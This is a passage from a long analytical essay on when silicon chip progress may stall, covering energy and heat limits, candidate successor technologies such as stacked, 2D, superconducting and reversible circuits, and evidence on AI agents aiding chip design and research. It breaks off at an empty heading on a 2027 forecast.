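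But much of that gain came early. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives the energy that Nvidia's chips need for a trillion 16-bit operations: 14.14 joules for the P100 of 2016, 1.28 for the A100 of 2020, and 0.44 for the B200 of 2024. The drop from 2016 to 2020 came largely from circuits that Nvidia added for AI arithmetic. From 2020 to 2024, efficiency doubled every 2.6 years, almost exactly the pace behind the 2044 date.

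The B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves room for a further gain of about 130-fold. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, may not use much of that room. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* notes that Rubin chips don't clearly do more computation per joule than Blackwell chips like the B200, because they draw around 2 kilowatts, up from about 1.

These dates depend on how much improvement remains as well as on its pace. At 2.7 years per doubling, a remaining improvement of 40-fold to 1,000-fold would bring silicon to its ceiling between about 2037 and 2050. If switches must be reliable, the second ceiling would arrive between 2065 and 2074 instead of in 2083. Progress would probably slow well before either ceiling, since engineers tend to make the easy improvements first.

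If nothing replaces silicon, energy efficiency can grow by at most about 15% a year on average from 2023 to 2060, because faster growth would exhaust the possible 207-fold gain before 2060. On this measure, Cegłowski's plateau could well arrive before the 2060s, but only after chips become roughly a hundred times as efficient as today's.

### Heat and delay in stacked chips

Once transistors stop shrinking, chipmakers can still add layers, but the heat from all of them has to leave through the same surface. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from a chip of 814 square millimetres, or about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. Ten such layers on the same footprint would send 8.6 watts through each square millimetre, because the sides of the stack are too thin to release much heat.

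To keep the stack as cool as a single chip, each layer would have to use a tenth of the energy, either by running more slowly or by becoming more efficient. So the limit on efficiency also limits how many layers are useful. At the 207-fold ceiling, about 200 layers could each work as fast as an H100 and together give off as much heat as a single H100 does now. Even then, the middle layers would run hotter than the outer ones. Memory is easier to stack because most of it is idle at any moment.

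Signals also take time to travel. Light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, and signals in thin wires are much slower. Markov points out that one cycle is already too short for a signal to cross a whole chip. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, while wider or taller ones take up space and add capacitance. Designers compensate by inserting repeaters, gates that strengthen the signal but do no calculation. Markov wrote in 2014 that repeaters made up 50% to 80% of all gates in high-performance chips.

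Stacking brings parts closer together. A trillion parts laid flat form a square a million parts wide, but stacked in a cube they are only 10,000 parts wide. The gain in speed is smaller. Markov uses a 1988 result by Fisher on how quickly many small processors can finish a calculation when signals between them take time. If one processor needs T steps, a flat machine needs at least about T^(1/3) steps and a solid one T^(1/4). A calculation that takes one processor a trillion steps would take at least about 10,000 steps on the flat machine and 1,000 on the solid one.

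Markov calls this "a significant but not dramatic speedup". The speedup also requires the number of layers to grow with the size of the calculation. A chip with a fixed number of layers gets a one-off gain, which could still be valuable.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated how fast a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could compute if the laws of physics were the only limit. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can go through at most 2E/πħ distinct steps a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the laptop could use all the energy in its mass, E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

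This machine's memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing those errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. A kilogram of matter kept in its ordinary state could still do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Limits like these barely affect a forecast for this century, because computers would reach many other limits first. *Media Monitor* puts the present gap in speed at roughly 35 orders of magnitude, which would take more than 230 years to close if speed doubled every two years. Lloyd estimated 250 years from 2000 and thought Moore's Law was highly unlikely to last that long.

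### Limits that were loose or avoided

Markov's survey gives some reason to doubt any proposed ceiling. His clearest example is the printing of chips. On a simple reading of diffraction theory, the smallest printable feature is half the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture, which is 69 nanometres for 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.4. Yet chipmakers used the same light for nodes from 45 down to 14 nanometres, by distorting the pattern on the mask so that it came out right after blurring and by exposing some layers more than once. The node names exaggerate how small the features were, but the features were still well below 69 nanometres.

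Limits on energy have a similar history. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 estimate that the technology of the day could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does nearly 50 billion, though with newer technology. Frank (2002) wrote in *The Physical Limits of Computing* that many fundamental limits were "only a few decades away". More than two decades later, the Landauer limit is still a few decades away.

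People have also overlooked limits. Markov recalls that the industry's roadmap once predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometre node, but actual processors reached 3 to 4 GHz. A separate roadmap from 2004 forecast quantum computers with 50 qubits by 2012, which was also far too optimistic. In both cases, the forecasters assumed that someone would solve problems that were still open.

He concludes that engineers can often get around the limits of a particular technology, while limits from first principles tend to be too loose to matter. The 207-fold ceiling belongs to a particular technology, so it could well be wrong. It could be too low if engineers get around it, or too high because it assumes that voltages will fall a long way, and they have hardly fallen in twenty years. The Landauer limit is much safer, since it assumes only that the computer erases information and isn't very cold.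 Cooling the computer lowers the limit, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as that saves.

### What an energy ceiling does to prices

Computing could still get cheaper if chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient. Ho and colleagues give the price of an H100 in August 2023 as $30,000. Running it at full power for five years takes about 30,700 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the total cost of buying and running it would fall 11-fold, from $33,000 to $3,000.

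If efficiency also rose 207-fold, the electricity for the same work would cost about $15. The total cost could then fall by a factor of about 2,200 before reaching that floor. If computing per dollar kept growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, this would take 19 years. At 20% a year, it would take 42 years, from 2023 to the mid-2060s.

These figures are upper bounds because chips will never be free, and data centres would also have to pay for buildings, cooling and power equipment. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that designers now value performance per watt more highly than performance per dollar of total cost, because new data centres struggle to secure enough electricity.

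Energy costs matter much less for a phone. One that uses 15 watt-hours a day costs about 55 cents a year to charge at the same electricity price. An energy ceiling would limit what the phone could do on its battery, but the phone could keep getting cheaper as long as manufacturing costs fell.

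## Technologies that could follow the silicon transistor

Today's kind of silicon chip could stop becoming more energy efficient before the 2060s, and its density is already growing slowly. For computing to keep improving at close to its old pace after that, a different technology will have to take over. Engineers have many candidates, most of which have worked in laboratories for years or decades, and the main difficulty is moving them into mass production.

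### Chips with many active layers

An ordinary chip has a single layer of transistors under a dozen or more layers of wiring. Manufacturers already stack finished chips, as they do in high-bandwidth memory, but they can't line up separate chips very precisely, so the connections between them are thick and few. In monolithic 3D integration, they would build a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first layer's wiring, then a third. The vertical connections could be nearly as fine as the rest of the wiring. This would raise transistor density and cut the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor.

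Temperature is the main obstacle in manufacturing. Making silicon transistors involves steps at around 1,000°C, but the finished wiring underneath survives only about 400°C. The upper layers therefore have to be made of a material that engineers can deposit below that limit.

Four American universities and the chipmaker SkyWater presented the most advanced example in December 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes a chip with silicon transistors at the bottom and, above them, carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores each bit as a high or low electrical resistance. No step in making the upper layers exceeded 415°C. The chip read its memory four times as fast as a flat chip of the same area and did four times as much computing.

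Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) adds that simulated versions with more layers had up to 12 times the performance of flat chips on AI programs. The researchers also see a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold better energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. This measure makes gains look large because it multiplies improvements in speed and energy use. A chip that is ten times as fast and uses a tenth of the energy counts as a 100-fold improvement, and a 1,000-fold improvement could come from a gain of about 32-fold in each.

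The fourfold gain is relative to old technology. SkyWater made the chip with its 90- and 130-nanometre processes, which leading chipmakers used in the early 2000s. SkyWater says it began work on nanotube chips in 2018, under a $61 million programme that the US military research agency DARPA funded. According to element14, an engineers' community site, the programme was supposed to produce chips that performed 50 times as well as 7-nanometre ones. Making a nanotube chip in a commercial factory is an achievement, but after seven years the result is still far from that goal.

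Niu, Long and colleagues at Purdue University built three layers of indium oxide transistors, more than 100,000 transistors in total, on one wafer (*200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors*, 2026). They can deposit the material at about 225°C, and the lower layers still worked after they added the upper ones. They also designed a four-layer AI chip but have only simulated it. In simulation, it ran the language model GPT-2 1.4 times as fast as a flat chip of the same technology, and a small version of another model, BERT, 2.9 times as fast.

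The Purdue design uses only n-type transistors, so it lacks the low idle power of CMOS. One remedy is to add a second material for the p-type transistors. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a group from KAUST in Saudi Arabia and two British universities did this with an organic semiconductor and stacked six layers of transistors. The group intended its circuits for large-area electronics, where speed matters much less than in a processor. MIT engineers have instead grown layers of high-quality semiconductor directly on one another, without a thick silicon wafer in between.

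Heat also limits which stacks are practical. *Thermal Analysis of a 3D Stacked High-Performance Commercial Microprocessor* (2020) reports that stacking one processor on another doubled the power density, which raises the temperature roughly in proportion. Splitting a processor into a layer of logic and a layer of memory left the peak power density about the same. The first stacked products will therefore probably combine a processor with memory rather than with another processor.

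Flash storage shows that stacking can revive a trend. Toshiba demonstrated layered flash in 2007, Samsung began mass production in 2013 with 24 layers, and manufacturers now build more than 300. Extra layers of flash are cheap because manufacturers etch one deep hole through the whole stack and form a memory cell at every layer it passes. Processors lack this advantage, since each layer of logic needs its own printing steps and costs about as much as the layer below. Stacked processors could therefore have far more transistors per square millimetre without each transistor getting much cheaper.

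### Two-dimensional materials and carbon nanotubes

Thinner channels leak less, but silicon conducts poorly when it is only a few nanometres thick because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. Molybdenum disulphide and a few similar materials form smooth sheets three atoms thick that still conduct reasonably well. Transistors made from such two-dimensional (2D) materials could have shorter channels than silicon ones, which would improve density and probably energy efficiency.

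In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC presented the best result so far, on a 300-millimetre wafer, the size that leading factories use. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and channels as short as 28 nanometres. The wafer carried both n-type and p-type transistors, and 94% of them worked, meaning they passed at least 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. The engineers reversed the usual order of manufacture by making the metal contacts first, then laying the 2D material across them and adding the gate on top. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) notes that they did all this with standard production tools.

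2D transistors have nearly caught up with silicon in pitch, at 50 nanometres against 48 for TSMC's N2, but they are still far too wide. The devices with a 50-nanometre pitch had channels at least 256 nanometres wide, whereas a whole N2 logic cell, which holds both types of transistor, is 132 nanometres high. As with CFETs, the share of faulty transistors is also still far too high for a processor.

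2D transistors also have a problem with contact resistance, because a metal electrode usually rests a few tenths of a nanometre above the 2D sheet without bonding to it, and electrons have to tunnel across the gap. This resistance matters more as transistors shrink. The industry's roadmap sets a target of at most 180 ohm-micrometres for total contact resistance after 2030. *Device-scaling constraints imposed by the van der Waals gap* (2025) calculates that contacts get close to that target only if engineers shrink or close the gap and also give the semiconductor a high density of charge carriers. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) adds that the design of large circuits from 2D transistors has barely started.

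The three partners nevertheless aim for mass production in Taiwan within five years, according to Chuang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan*. That would be remarkably fast for a processor, but it is more plausible for something simpler, such as a few large transistors on the back of a silicon chip, which imec also lists as a use.

Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tubes about a nanometre wide. Electrons pass through them with few collisions, so a nanotube transistor can carry a lot of current at a low voltage. Most of the remaining efficiency gains in ordinary chips depend on lowering the voltage. Nanotubes also suit the upper layers of a chip, because engineers can deposit, align and connect them below 400°C.

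Carbon nanotubes may also help with cooling, though on published figures a layer of them wouldn't carry heat away much better than silicon. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) gives a thermal conductivity of 1,000 to 6,000 watts per metre-kelvin for a single nanotube, but only 50 to 200 for a network of aligned ones. Silicon's is about 150.

Researchers made the first nanotube transistor in 1998, and in 2019 an MIT group built a simple processor with more than 14,000 of them. About a third of nanotubes naturally behave like metals and can't be switched off, so manufacturers have to remove nearly all of these. They also need better contacts, thinner insulation under the gate and a reliable way to make both types of transistor. SkyWater's chip suggests that nanotubes could first enter production as a supplement to a silicon layer that does the demanding work.

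### Superconducting circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Superconducting logic uses niobium at about 4 kelvin (−269°C), and its basic component is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. Depending on the design, a bit is either a tiny magnetic pulse or the direction of a current. The fastest designs run above 100 GHz, more than twenty times the clock rate at which silicon stalled. The most efficient design, AQFP, changes the current gradually and loses very little energy.

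Johnson (2025), in *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic*, a talk from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compares AQFP with 5-nanometre silicon:

| Task | Silicon | AQFP | Advantage before cooling | Advantage after cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two 4-bit numbers | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ J | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J | about 100,000-fold | about 100-fold |
| Multiply two 4-bit numbers | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | about 100,000-fold | about 100-fold |
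| Move one bit | 10⁻¹³ J | 10⁻¹⁹ J | about a million-fold | about 1,000-fold |

Cooling reduces the energy advantage of superconducting circuits by a factor of about 1,000. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, and real ones need several times more. The remaining 100-fold advantage over silicon is still large, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that silicon could become 207 times more efficient, which would put it ahead of today's superconducting circuits.

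Size is the bigger difficulty. A superconducting loop has to hold at least one quantum of magnetic flux, and flux equals inductance times current, so cutting the current to save energy requires a larger inductor. An older process fits about a million junctions on a square centimetre, and Johnson's group thinks 100 million is achievable. An H100 has nearly 10 billion transistors per square centimetre. In 2025, a group in Yokohama demonstrated a multiplier that used 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per calculation, but its 1,624 junctions were on a chip of 4 square millimetres, which could hold almost 400 million transistors at the H100's density. Stray magnetic fields can also get trapped in the metal as it cools and disrupt the circuits.

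Superconducting memory is even less dense. Stockholm University's *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory* calls the lack of dense memory the field's main bottleneck and gives the area of a conventional superconducting memory cell, which stores one bit, as around 100 square micrometres. N2 fits about 3,800 bits of SRAM into that area. The Stockholm group reduced the cell to one square micrometre by storing the bit in a vortex, a current circulating around a thread of magnetic field.

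In October 2026, physicists in Jerusalem measured how little energy such a bit might need. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of defects a few nanometres apart in a niobium film, where a vortex could rest in either of two places. They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor. The energy lost showed up as a lag between the push and the vortex's movement.

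The measurement was of a full cycle, which moves the vortex there and back every time. Erasing a bit moves it only one way, and only in the half of cases where it isn't already in the right place. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated the erasure and found that it should take a quarter of the energy of a full cycle. That came to about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations a second, and they expect about ten times the limit at 250 million operations a second.

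The bit isn't yet a usable memory. In the pair of defects behind the estimate, heat made the vortex hop about 7,000 times a second, so it would lose its bit within a fraction of a millisecond. Other pairs held their vortex much more firmly, and the most firmly held one took the most energy to move. The estimate also excludes the circuitry for reading and writing.

The figure of five times the Landauer limit also leaves out the energy used for cooling. The limit is proportional to temperature, so five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is only 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the room-temperature limit. Cooling with a perfect refrigerator would raise the total to exactly five times the room-temperature limit, and Johnson's factor of 1,000 would raise it to about 70 times. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration considerably reduces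 the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. With Johnson's factor, the advantage would be about a thousand-fold.

Superconducting computers might suit large data centres, where many processors can share a refrigerator. Nobody is going to carry one in a pocket.

### Reversible computing

A logic gate in an ordinary chip charges a wire to send a 1 and drains it to send a 0, losing the signal's energy as heat. Reversible computing would recover most of that energy and reuse it.

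Suppose a wire has capacitance C, and the transistor that charges it has resistance R. An ordinary gate connects the wire straight to a supply at voltage V. Charge equal to CV flows in, so the supply gives up CV² of energy. Only half of that ends up on the wire. The rest becomes heat in the transistor, however large or small its resistance is:

Heat from sudden charging = ½CV²

Now suppose the supply starts at zero and rises steadily to V over a time T. The voltage on the wire keeps up with it, so there is never much voltage across the transistor. The current is CV/T, and the heat is the current squared, multiplied by the resistance and the time:

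Heat from gradual charging = (CV/T)² × R × T = CV² × RC/T

When a wire is charged gradually, doubling the charging time halves the energy lost as heat. For a wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, charged through a 10,000-ohm transistor from a 0.7-volt supply, the resistance times the capacitance (RC) is 10 picoseconds. Charging the wire suddenly takes about 30 picoseconds and wastes 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Charging it gradually over a nanosecond takes about 33 times as long but wastes only 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a 50th as much. Lowering the supply voltage just as gradually afterwards returns the charge to the supply.

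A chip that ran 33 times slower would need 33 times as many circuits, and so about 33 times the area, to do the same work in the same time. Using so many more circuits to save electricity makes no sense at present prices, because an H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years. It could make sense if chips became very cheap or electricity very scarce. Reversible logic also suits stacked chips, because chipmakers could put the extra circuits in layers that would otherwise overheat.

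Going ever slower doesn't help forever, because transistors leak all the time. If each wire's transistor leaks power P, the total loss is:

Loss per operation = CV² × RC/T + P × T

The first part shrinks as T grows, and the second part increases. Ho and colleagues assume that each transistor with fins leaks about 10⁻¹³ watts. With that leakage, the best T for this wire is about 200 nanoseconds. The loss is then about 5,000 times smaller than with sudden charging, but each step takes 6,600 times as long.

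The logic also has to change, because a circuit can recover the charge on a wire only if it still has a record of whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. It therefore can't throw away intermediate results. Charles Bennett of IBM showed in 1973 how to deal with this by running the calculation, copying the answer, then running everything backwards to restore the starting state. This at least doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. The power supply must also absorb the returning energy and release it again, and any loss there reduces the energy saved.

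Physicists have already moved bits around a superconducting register at up to about 1.4 GHz while releasing less heat per shift than the Landauer limit. This is possible because the limit applies to erasing bits, and shifting a bit erases nothing. A less uniform version of the register released at least 16 times the limit, so small imperfections can greatly increase the heat released. In silicon, the start-up Vaire Computing planned a 2025 test chip that would recover energy from an arithmetic circuit. The company estimated that a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency was ten to fifteen years away. That is close to the 5,000-fold result for a single wire, which leaves very little allowance for losses in the rest of a computer.

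### Light and spin

Light can carry data without charging a wire, so the energy needed hardly depends on distance. Optical fibres already connect the racks in data centres, and in 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts in the same package as the chip. These improvements are likely to continue because optical links replace the longest and most wasteful wires without changing the transistors.

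Calculating with light is harder. Beams normally pass through each other unaffected, so it is difficult to make one beam switch another, as a transistor does with electric signals. Optical parts also can't be much smaller than the wavelength, which is over a micrometre for the light in common use. Light is better suited to multiplying and adding, which can be done by dimming and combining beams. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran several standard AI models. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100. Converting between electronic and optical signals uses much of the power, and memory remains electronic.

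Spin-based devices store information in the magnetism of electrons. The successful one is magnetic memory (MRAM), which has been on sale since 2006 and keeps its contents without power. It serves as a small, durable memory in some chips but is not dense enough to replace DRAM. In 2018, Intel researchers proposed a logic device that they calculated would use 10 to 30 times less energy per switch than CMOS. Nobody has built a processor from it, and magnets tend to take about a nanosecond to flip, much longer than a transistor takes to switch. Switches that are slow but use little energy would have the same trade-off between energy and chip area as reversible computing.

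### Why quantum computers won't replace ordinary ones

Quantum computers do a different job from silicon chips, though popular accounts often present them as the next step. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. But reading n qubits yields only n ordinary bits, whose values are a matter of chance, so a quantum computer is not equivalent to a machine that tries 2ⁿ answers at once. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

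Quantum computers could solve some problems with the right structure, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, exponentially faster than the best known methods on ordinary computers. They have no known worthwhile advantage for most everyday computing, such as displaying a web page or keeping accounts.

Searching is an intermediate case. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N in about 0.8 × √N steps, so searching a trillion possibilities takes about 785,000 steps. But qubits are error-prone, and correcting their errors makes each step slow. If a step took a millisecond, the search would take 13 minutes. An ordinary chip that checked a billion possibilities a second would finish in at most 17 minutes, and a thousand such chips would finish within a second. A thousand quantum computers would still take 25 seconds, because dividing the search among them speeds it up only by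 a factor of √1,000, or about 32. With a million times as many possibilities, a single quantum computer would take 9 days and a single ordinary chip up to 32 years. At these speeds, quantum computers have a large advantage only on very large searches.

In 2024 Google showed with its Willow chip that using more qubits to protect each piece of information can lower the error rate, as a large quantum computer would require. That computer would also need ordinary processors alongside it to detect and correct errors. By the 2060s quantum computing could be very important to chemistry and cryptography, even if it does not make phones faster.

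### From the laboratory to the factory

New chip technology takes a long time to reach mass production. Engineers at Hitachi described a transistor with an upright fin in 1989, and Intel began mass production of such transistors, now called FinFETs, in 2011. Hiroo Kinoshita's group in Japan printed the first images with extreme ultraviolet light around 1986, but TSMC didn't use the technique in mass production until 2019.

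| Technology | First demonstration | Mass production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2011 | 22 years |
| Magnetic memory | 1995 | 2006 | 11 years |
| Layered flash | 2007 | 2013 | 6 years |

The starting dates are debatable. Researchers at Berkeley made the first transistors called FinFETs in the late 1990s, and counting from then would shorten the FinFET's lag to about 13 years. EUV took longest because nearly everything about it was new. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML needed a vacuum and special mirrors. It also needed a light source that fires a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. Layered flash, by contrast, mostly used materials and machines that factories already had.

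For a technology to shape the computers of the 2060s, manufacturers would probably have to produce it in volume by about 2055. If it took as long to go from first demonstration to volume production as FinFETs and EUV did, it would have to be demonstrated between 2022 and 2033. So a successor to silicon that needs as much new machinery as they did either exists already or will have to appear within about seven years. One as easy to adopt as layered flash could be demonstrated as late as 2049.

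All the candidates here pass this test, but the table understates the wait because it includes only technologies that succeeded. Nanotube transistors are already 28 years old and still aren't in mass production, and some ideas never get there.

### How often successors succeed

Most proposed replacements have failed, including some well-funded ones. In 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, a memory that they said was up to 1,000 times faster than flash and ten times denser than DRAM. It reached the market in 2017 and worked, but its speed advantage was much smaller than claimed. It also cost more than flash and was slower than DRAM, and layered flash kept getting cheaper. Micron gave up on it in 2021, and Intel did the same in 2022, writing off $559 million.

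Superconducting logic has failed once before. IBM worked on a computer based on superconducting Josephson junctions for over a decade and ended the main project in 1983, partly because silicon was improving so quickly. Gallium arsenide, a faster semiconductor than silicon, was expected to take over supercomputers in the 1990s, but the company Seymour Cray founded to build a gallium arsenide supercomputer went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide is still used in radio chips, so a technology can succeed commercially without replacing silicon in processors.

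The optimist's reply is that only one candidate has to work. If each of seven has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

If each candidate has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30%. These percentages are only illustrations, and treating the candidates' outcomes as independent is generous. The candidates compete for the same engineers and factories, and cheap silicon could keep them all out of the market. Suppose there is a 50% chance that silicon does keep them all out, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance. Each candidate then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 40%, so having many candidates helps less than it would if their outcomes were independent.

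On the other hand, IBM and Intel's failed projects had to compete with silicon while it was improving rapidly. During the twenty years it took to perfect a successor, silicon's density rose a thousandfold. If density now doubles only once a decade, it will rise only fourfold in the same time. This seems like a good reason to expect a somewhat better success rate than in the past, at least for technologies that improve density.

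Past successes such as FinFETs, EUV and layered flash changed one part of an existing factory and kept the rest, whereas Josephson computers needed everything to be new. By that standard, extra layers, 2D channels and optical links have the best prospects. Low-temperature materials also help with stacking, so progress on one makes the other more likely. Superconducting logic is less likely to succeed. Although an ordinary factory could make reversible logic, it is also less likely to succeed because designers would have to start again with circuits and software.

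The likelier candidates offer smaller gains. Stacking layers has produced a fourfold improvement in hardware and a twelvefold improvement in simulation, but each further layer adds cost. Reversible computing could in principle bring gains in the thousands, but it needs cheap layers first. One success would not necessarily restore exponential growth, because Moore's Law lasted only as the same basic step, making everything smaller, worked more than twenty times in a row. Of these candidates, only stacking could be repeated that often, and manufacturers would have to keep reducing both the heat and the cost of each layer.

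## Whether AI could speed up chip research

New chip technologies have often taken twenty years or more to get from the laboratory to the factory, but people did all of that research. If AI did much of it, the next technology might not take as long. The argument that progress could speed up again goes roughly like this:

1. Chip progress has slowed because each step needs more research effort than the last.
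2. AI can supply that effort cheaply.
3. Thinking and simulation make up enough of chip research that doing them faster would speed up the whole.
4. So the slowdown may reverse.

Although the third premise is doubtful, the first has good support. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of transistor counts took about 15% more researchers than the one before. If researchers were all that mattered, speeding up density growth from a doubling every ten years to one every two would take five times as many researchers as now, and keeping that pace until 2060 would take nearly 50 times as many. Chip companies couldn't hire that many engineers, but they might be able to run that many AI agents.

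### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could lead to more computing, which could then lead to better AI. In the software loop, AI improves the methods and data that developers use to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

The feedback loops run at different speeds because some improvements take much longer to test and deploy than others. Developers can test a change to AI software within hours or days, then copy it to every machine they own. A new chip takes months to make and doesn't improve the chips already in use. Raising production requires building factories, which takes years.

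Forethought estimates that the software loop has the most room for improvement, about 12 orders of magnitude. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then still a future model, would take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. It added another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution doesn't produce optimal designs. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle. These numbers are guesses. Software progress wouldn't improve chips directly, so it matters to hardware mainly because it could produce AI researchers who then work on chips.

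The production loop could increase computing even if chips never improved. Forethought thinks AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply 3,000-fold, which together would give AI 300,000 times as much power. But generating that much solar power would use a large part of the sunlight reaching the ground, so the figure is hardly a forecast for the 2060s.

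### AI in chip design

Google has used AI to lay out its TPU chips for several generations. Its system, AlphaChip, treats layout as a game in which it places the parts of a circuit on a grid one after another. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that it placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks of the next generation, Trillium, with 6.2% less. Shorter wires save energy, but even if a chip used all its energy in those wires, a 6.2% cut would equal only a little over two months of progress at the recent rate of 40% a year.

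Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a newer system, AlphaEvolve, is now a regular tool in TPU design. It proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into the next generation of TPUs. In two days it also found better rules for which data a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months.

AI agents can now design whole chips, though so far only fairly simple ones. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that turned a plain-language description of a small processor system into a layout that passed the standard checks before manufacture, with no human intervention after the start. The agents were less consistent at writing assertions, which are formal statements of what a circuit must do. When they worked from machine-written descriptions, 91% of their assertions exactly matched the reference, compared with 87%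 for the underlying model alone. When they worked from descriptions by human experts, 78% matched, compared with 82% for the model alone.

The start-up Architect Labs has gone further with the architecture. Its AI agents designed a processor called Frostbite, based on a 1990 idea that treats a program as a web of connected nodes, many of which the chip can rewrite at once. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that Frostbite was 4.59 times as efficient as an ordinary core across 25 test programs. The agents had tuned the design on ten of those programs, and on the other 15 it was 3.83 times as efficient. That is still a large advantage, but the ordinary core was small and simple, and Frostbite exists only in simulation and can't run existing software.

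An earlier design from the same company, an AI accelerator called Redwood, does run on hardware. It runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. AI wrote the circuit description, tests and drivers in under two weeks. Industry analyst Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

Established companies are adopting such tools too. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys expects to put seven specialised design agents on general sale by the end of 2026.

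Cheaper chip design could matter quite a lot. A large team can take years to design one processor core, so companies only design chips that will sell in large numbers. If a design took two weeks, companies could make chips for many more programs. But specialising a chip for a task mostly gives a one-time gain, and none of these results makes a transistor smaller or cheaper. AI would have to help with materials and manufacturing to do that, and there is much less to report in those areas. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* announced in October 2026 that AI agents had found two candidates for a semiconductor that is magnetic at room temperature, which might suit spin-based devices.

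### Choosing experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested chose an experiment, a second model wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, and the first model used the results to choose the next experiment. This continued for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules. The study then compared how much chip time the model and the best expert needed to reach the same score.

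Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Other results from the same test are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few problems, the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found that none had a truly new component. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so perhaps the problems didn't require one.

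AI seems weaker at choosing which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and other researchers would agree about 77% of the time. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This weakness matters in chip research because a company that backs the wrong successor to silicon can lose ten years.

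### The forecast for 2027

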